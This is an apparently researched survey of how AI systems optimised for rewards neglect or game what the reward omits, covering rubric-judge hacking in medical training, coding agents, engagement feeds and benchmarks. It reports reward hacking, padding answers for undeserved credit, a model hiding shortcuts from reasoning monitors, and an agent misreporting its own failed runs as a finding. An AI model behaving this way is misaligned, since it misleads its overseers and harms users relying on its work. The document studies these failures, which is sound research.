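Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether competition between firms would restrain a misaligned AI. Each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and its score from this task, ψ ln(1 + b/b₀), where ψ is the weight on the score and b₀ determines how quickly the gains diminish. The firm's owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

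Price changes partly limit how much the agents divert. If all of them divert more, firms produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Another unit of useful AI work then adds more profit, because such work is scarcer and the labour that complements it is cheaper. The agents care about profit, so they divert less than they would at the old wage. If ψ is small enough, they may divert nothing. In Wang and Huang's model, by contrast, some distortion occurs at any λ above zero if every dimension gets some effort.

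Prices do not correct harm to other firms. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys much of the economy's output. No single agent can noticeably change this risk, so each ignores its own contribution. The disaster also cuts profits without reducing the agent's score, so a higher risk makes diversion relatively more attractive. Agents therefore divert little when they expect little diversion and a lot when they expect a lot. One set of parameters produces three outcomes, each consistent with agents' expectations (output without diversion is 1).

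| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster | Expected output left for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.66 | 0.01 |

The middle outcome is unstable because a small error in expectations would grow until the economy reached one of the other outcomes. Pinter chose these parameters, including a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of output, to show that several outcomes are possible. To get something closer to a forecast, Pinter asked four language models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence because the values are guesses about hypothetical firms, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

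Price discipline also depends on the agent caring about profit and knowing enough about wages and revenue to respond to them. A coding agent trained only to pass tests would not respond to a change in wages, because its objective does not include profit. The model therefore fits a manager with a side interest better than it fits a machine maximising a proxy that leaves out profit.

Firms can install too much capacity because each ignores the effect of its investment on wages and on the risk of disaster. A small cut by all firms together would then leave people better off. With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose one industry makes software and the other makes devices that need it. If the device makers install more capacity, software becomes scarcer and its price rises, which draws the software industry's agents back to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, a small charge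 on capacity in one industry raises welfare, while a charge in the other lowers it. A government would need detailed knowledge of both industries to set separate charges, but a small equal charge on both raised welfare in all 27 variants Pinter tried.

Firms can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that reduce the agent's gain from gaming its evaluation. More checking by every firm doesn't necessarily help, because useful production then expands, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable again. Pinter finds that welfare rises if firms pay for the extra checks by installing slightly less capacity.

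## Do trained AI systems neglect what their reward leaves out?

In the best-measured cases, trained AI systems do neglect what their reward leaves out. When researchers train a language model against a checklist, its answers meet more of the listed items but become longer and less relevant, and some qualities missing from the list end up much worse than before training. The evidence on coding agents, recommender systems and benchmark scores is weaker, mainly because outsiders rarely know which rewards the developers used and can't compare the same system before and after training.

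A reward can rise while quality falls for at least three reasons. In a school, they would look like this:

- *Omission*: the test doesn't cover discussion, so the teacher stops leading discussions.
- *Error*: the examiner gives marks for blank answers, so pupils leave blanks.
- *Interference*: the teacher corrects the pupils' answers before the examiner sees them.

The multitask models and the theorems on omitted attributes concern what a reward or performance measure leaves out. A better examiner would correct errors in grading but would not encourage discussion if the exam leaves it out, so the remedy depends on whether an experiment has found an error or an omission.

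### Learned rewards

A developer who cannot write down what makes an answer good can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models on its ratings, and optimised against those proxies. The gold reward rises to a peak and then falls, according to the summary in *Rubric Dropout* (2026).

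The curves were regular enough to fit with simple formulas. Let d be the distance between the optimised model and the original, defined as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When the researchers sampled many answers and kept the one that the proxy rated highest, the gold score changed by about

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. With reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d). If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the first formula gives a gain that peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and has vanished when d is 10. The surplus in Baker's model follows the same curve as the bonus rate rises. There the teacher's cost of effort eventually exceeds the benefit, while here the mistakes in the proxy do the damage.

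This is error rather than omission, because the proxies were trained on ratings of exactly the quantity the researchers cared about but learned it imperfectly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's accuracy among the best answers matters more than its average accuracy, since optimisation leads to those answers. That fits the theoretical point that a proxy can be right almost everywhere and still be unsafe.

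Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied something closer to omission in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), where they gave simulated agents deliberately flawed rewards. One agent controlled some of the cars where a side road joins a motorway, and it was rewarded for average speed instead of average journey time. A sufficiently capable agent kept the motorway fast by blocking the side road. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one.

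### A judge that makes mistakes

Many researchers now replace the reward model with a *rubric*, a checklist written for each question, with items such as "advises calling an ambulance". Another language model, the judge, decides which items an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those items as a share of the total. A rubric shows more clearly what the reward covers, which makes it easier to distinguish what the reward leaves out from what it scores wrongly.

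Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, to grade answers against rubrics, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's scores were not used in training, so any gap between them and the judge's scores came from the judge.

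Every 25 training steps, they listed the items the judge had just started giving credit for and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel on untrained answers | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
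| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the model's new gains were undeserved credit. The panel's score rose much less than the weak judge's and then levelled off. The weak judge made ordinary mistakes. In about a third of the 53,447 cases, for example, it accepted an answer that met only one of an item's two requirements. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

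HealthBench is a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors. On it, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. The weak-judge result resembles Gao's curve, and the decline again comes from errors in the judge's scoring.

Errors in a judge's scoring can also lower quality in absolute terms. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench. The training reward rose, but stronger judges found that the answers met fewer of the rubric's items. The training judge sometimes gave high marks for an item when the required information was entirely absent. Omission from the rubric cannot explain this decline, because the answers got worse on items the rubric included.

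A developer could try to stop training before such a decline, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop that doesn't require the panel. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, collected its answers, and compared how likely the model was to write those answers with and without the rubric. When training goes well, the model learns to answer as if it could see the rubric, so the gap between the two probabilities narrows. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas the weak judge's score never indicated when to stop.

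But the signal only measures progress on the rubric. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though other evidence shows that the answers had become worse by then.

### A judge that is right about the wrong list

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omission by having the same panel of three frontier models compare the model's answers before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of medical questions when it was given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it was not. The panel's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 changed as follows.

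| Quality of the answer | Change after training |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The unlisted qualities got worse, rather than just improving more slowly than the listed ones. Replacing the weak judge with the strong, more accurate one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but did not eliminate it.

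The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer can be bloated or subtly wrong. During training, the share of "contains" items that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share they met of the other kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

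This evidence is limited because the experiment had only one training run per configuration, the link to the rubrics' composition is a correlation, and the raters were language models. Such raters tend to favour long answers, though, so that bias probably doesn't explain their preference for the shorter answers from before training. The raters didn't score flattery, so the experiment doesn't show whether it rose too.

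### Missing items or badly weighted ones?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributed it instead to the weighted sum that turns the judge's verdicts into a reward. Because the points are added, a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points with advice nobody asked for.

The experiments trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and scored their medical answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's rubrics for each question, the kind of score that training aims to raise. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that practising doctors wrote and training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text. A language model that was not involved in the training gave both scores. The table gives averages over three runs with the 4B model.

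| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall verdict on the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Items rewritten as groups, each with a failure clause | 35.0 | 36.8 |

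The weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered one test prompt, "My baby has a fever", with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

The incentive could be seen before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point.

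| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same items in groups | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

These figures are rough estimates of the reward's marginal products. Under the weighted sum, a model scores higher if it deletes the key advice and adds one more medical term.

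Grouping changes the incentive because an item earns credit only if the model also meets every other item in its group. Suppose a group has three items worth 1 each, and the model meets two of them 90 per cent of the time and the hard one 20 per cent of the time. If the score is a sum, raising any of these chances by ten percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected score. If the model must meet all three, the group is worth 3 and the model earns it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2. The model then gains most by improving on the hard item, where ten more percentage points add 3 × 0.1 × 0.81 ≈ 0.24, compared with 3 × 0.1 × 0.18 ≈ 0.05 on an easy one.

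The sum is only part of the problem, since even the best variant recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. Deleting the key advice still lowers the score only slightly under all three rewards, so the grouped versions seem to work mainly by no longer rewarding padding. A judge that gives one verdict on a whole list may mark down a rambling answer even though no item mentions rambling. If so, part of the recovery comes from the judge considering qualities the list omits, which would support the explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues prefer.

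Each failure clause explicitly adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids its group whatever else the answer contains. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. The remedy therefore combines better weights with a longer list of conditions, which someone still has to think of.

Another remedy, proposed in *Rubric Dropout*, is to leave out rubric items at random during training. Random omission would give a risk-averse worker a reason to spread effort across the items, but it gives no such reason to a model that maximises its average reward. If the method helps, it is probably by making the judge's quirks harder to learn.

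### Is there a shared resource?

In the theory, a machine reduces an omitted attribute because that frees resources for the proxy. Answer length, the most obvious such resource here, was not scarce. The limit was 8,192 tokens, and 10,900 characters of English take up roughly a third of that, so the model had ample room to put the right advice first and add everything else afterwards. Wang and Huang's model assumes a fixed budget of effort, which also doesn't fit a system whose answers became four times as long.

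The extra material is better described as doing the harm itself. It buries the advice and uses up the reader's limited attention. It also adds mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that trained models made more factual claims and more incorrect ones. The number of incorrect claims would rise with the total even if the share of false claims stayed the same. In Baker's terms, padding raises the measure and lowers the true value, as coaching pupils in tricks does when it leaves them worse off. Nothing measured got worse in the Kenyan case, where teachers had time to spare, but these models' answers got worse even though they had space to spare.

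Length alone does not determine how appropriate an answer is; what the extra text contains also matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a tighter limit shortened the answers by 42 per cent and left appropriateness almost unchanged. Those answers were probably still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. But the rewritten groups produced answers of about 9,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model, and still scored much higher on appropriateness than the shortened answers.

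The pattern also varies by subject. The table shows the change in appropriateness under the weighted sum, and how often two language models preferred the untrained version when they saw the answers without a rubric.

| Subject | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
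| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

In writing, the unrewarded quality improved, and both raters almost always preferred the trained model. The paper does not establish why. Writing rubrics may ask for things that a response cannot achieve just by mentioning them, so that effort on the listed items also improves the rest. The tasks would then be complements. In science, the two raters disagree almost completely, so any claim about overall quality depends on which model does the rating.

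The decline also came quickly. In medicine, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps and ended at 23.8. Any initial improvement in this quality, as in Gao's curves, was over within 50 steps. Coverage rose meanwhile, so a developer who valued coverage enough might still see an overall gain. The early stopping rules discussed above would therefore require a judgment of how much each quality is worth.

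Another way to limit optimisation is to penalise the model for moving away from its original form. A strong enough penalty restored appropriateness, but only because the model nearly stopped learning. Training a model to copy good example answers, with no reward at all, worked better. Appropriateness reached 66.3 and coverage rose by about nine points, presumably because the examples conveyed qualities that the lists left out. At the 8B scale, however, the same method lowered the score on a test of graduate-level science by 12 points.

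### Code that passes the tests

Developers can train a coding agent by running the programs it writes against tests and rewarding it when they pass. The tests check what a program does with particular inputs, but they usually don't check whether another programmer can read it, and they may miss a security hole. The theory therefore predicts that readability and security will suffer if they compete with passing the tests.

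The largest comparison found little sign of such neglect. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 proposed code changes from five commercial agents, along with changes from matched human programmers, through review, acceptance and 90 days of maintenance. Overall, the agents' code had fewer "security smells", patterns that often indicate a vulnerability, than the human code. None of the five agents created more maintenance work per line than the human programmers did. The differences between products were larger. Project maintainers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as human changes, and changes by Devin, another company's agent, 1.3 times as often.

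This result is good news for users, but it doesn't test the theory well. The study compares agents with people, whereas a test for neglect would compare an agent with the same agent without the reward. An agent could write safer code than most people and still write less safe code than it did before its last round of training on tests. The developers may also have rewarded security directly. Maintenance only begins once someone accepts a change, so reviewers had already filtered out some of the bad code. A figure per line would also leave out any extra work caused by agents writing more lines for the same job.

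*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) concludes that agents' code can affect later maintenance, and recommends evaluations that measure more than immediate task completion. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because code can be harder to build on without being insecure.

A proper test would follow the design of the medical experiments. Researchers would take one model, train it further with passing tests as the only reward, and have reviewers score the security and readability of its code before and after. Until someone does this, we won't know whether the unrewarded qualities of code get worse or just improve more slowly than the pass rate.

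Agents can also pass a check without doing the task. This is closer to interference than to omission, but trying to suppress it can create an omission. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), describes a small training run in which the reward put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

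### Feeds that maximise engagement

A social media feed that favours posts with many clicks and replies resembles the platform in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm, which favoured posts likely to attract engagement. The audit compared the algorithm's feed with one that showed the newest posts first.

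The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked for them.

The newest-first feed is the unoptimised baseline, so the audit is evidence that optimisation made an unrewarded quality worse, rather than just failing to improve it. However, the evidence covers only political posts, and a feed could choose badly among those but well among other kinds of post. The audit also predates Twitter's 2023 renaming to X and any changes to the ranking since then.

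The shared resource is easy to identify here, because people read only so many posts and every hostile post takes the place of another. If the aim was to show people what they like, engagement may also be a plainly mistaken measure, since an angry reply counts in favour of a post that the replier disliked. Better measurement could correct that error by separating approving replies from angry ones, but it would still leave the reader's feelings about political opponents out of the objective.

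Milli and colleagues also examined a ranking based on what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may have reinforced people's existing views by showing them more posts they agreed with. A measure closer to users' wishes can still leave out something that matters, perhaps more to other people than to the users.

### Benchmark scores and real work

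Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models. Developers usually use them for evaluation rather than as a reward, but they also compete on benchmark scores and sometimes train towards them. This might cause abilities that benchmarks don't cover to lag behind.

The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single index and also grades models on work that its own staff do. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 such tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees.

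A month later, Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the employee standard. A top score on the index therefore does not guarantee acceptable work.

These shortfalls don't establish neglect, because neither round shows that any ability got worse. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. At most, performance seems to have risen more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, and nobody has identified a resource that training would have shifted from real work to benchmarks.

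Similar scores on an index can also conceal different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it in software by 164 to 167. An employer who needs software would rank Fable 5.1 higher. The benchmarks cover software, so the problem is how the index weights skills, not that it omits one.

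The models' failures at work do seem to involve qualities that benchmarks rarely score. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, it included too much information to communicate clearly. The medical answers had the same fault, but there is no evidence that a similar reward caused it in the graphic.

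Epoch's own score is the share of criteria met, so meeting easy criteria can offset missing hard ones. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that the models may have met mostly the easier criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work from an employee. They use the score only for evaluation. If a developer used it as a training reward, a model could probably raise its score for some time by meeting more of the easy criteria without producing anything that Epoch would accept.
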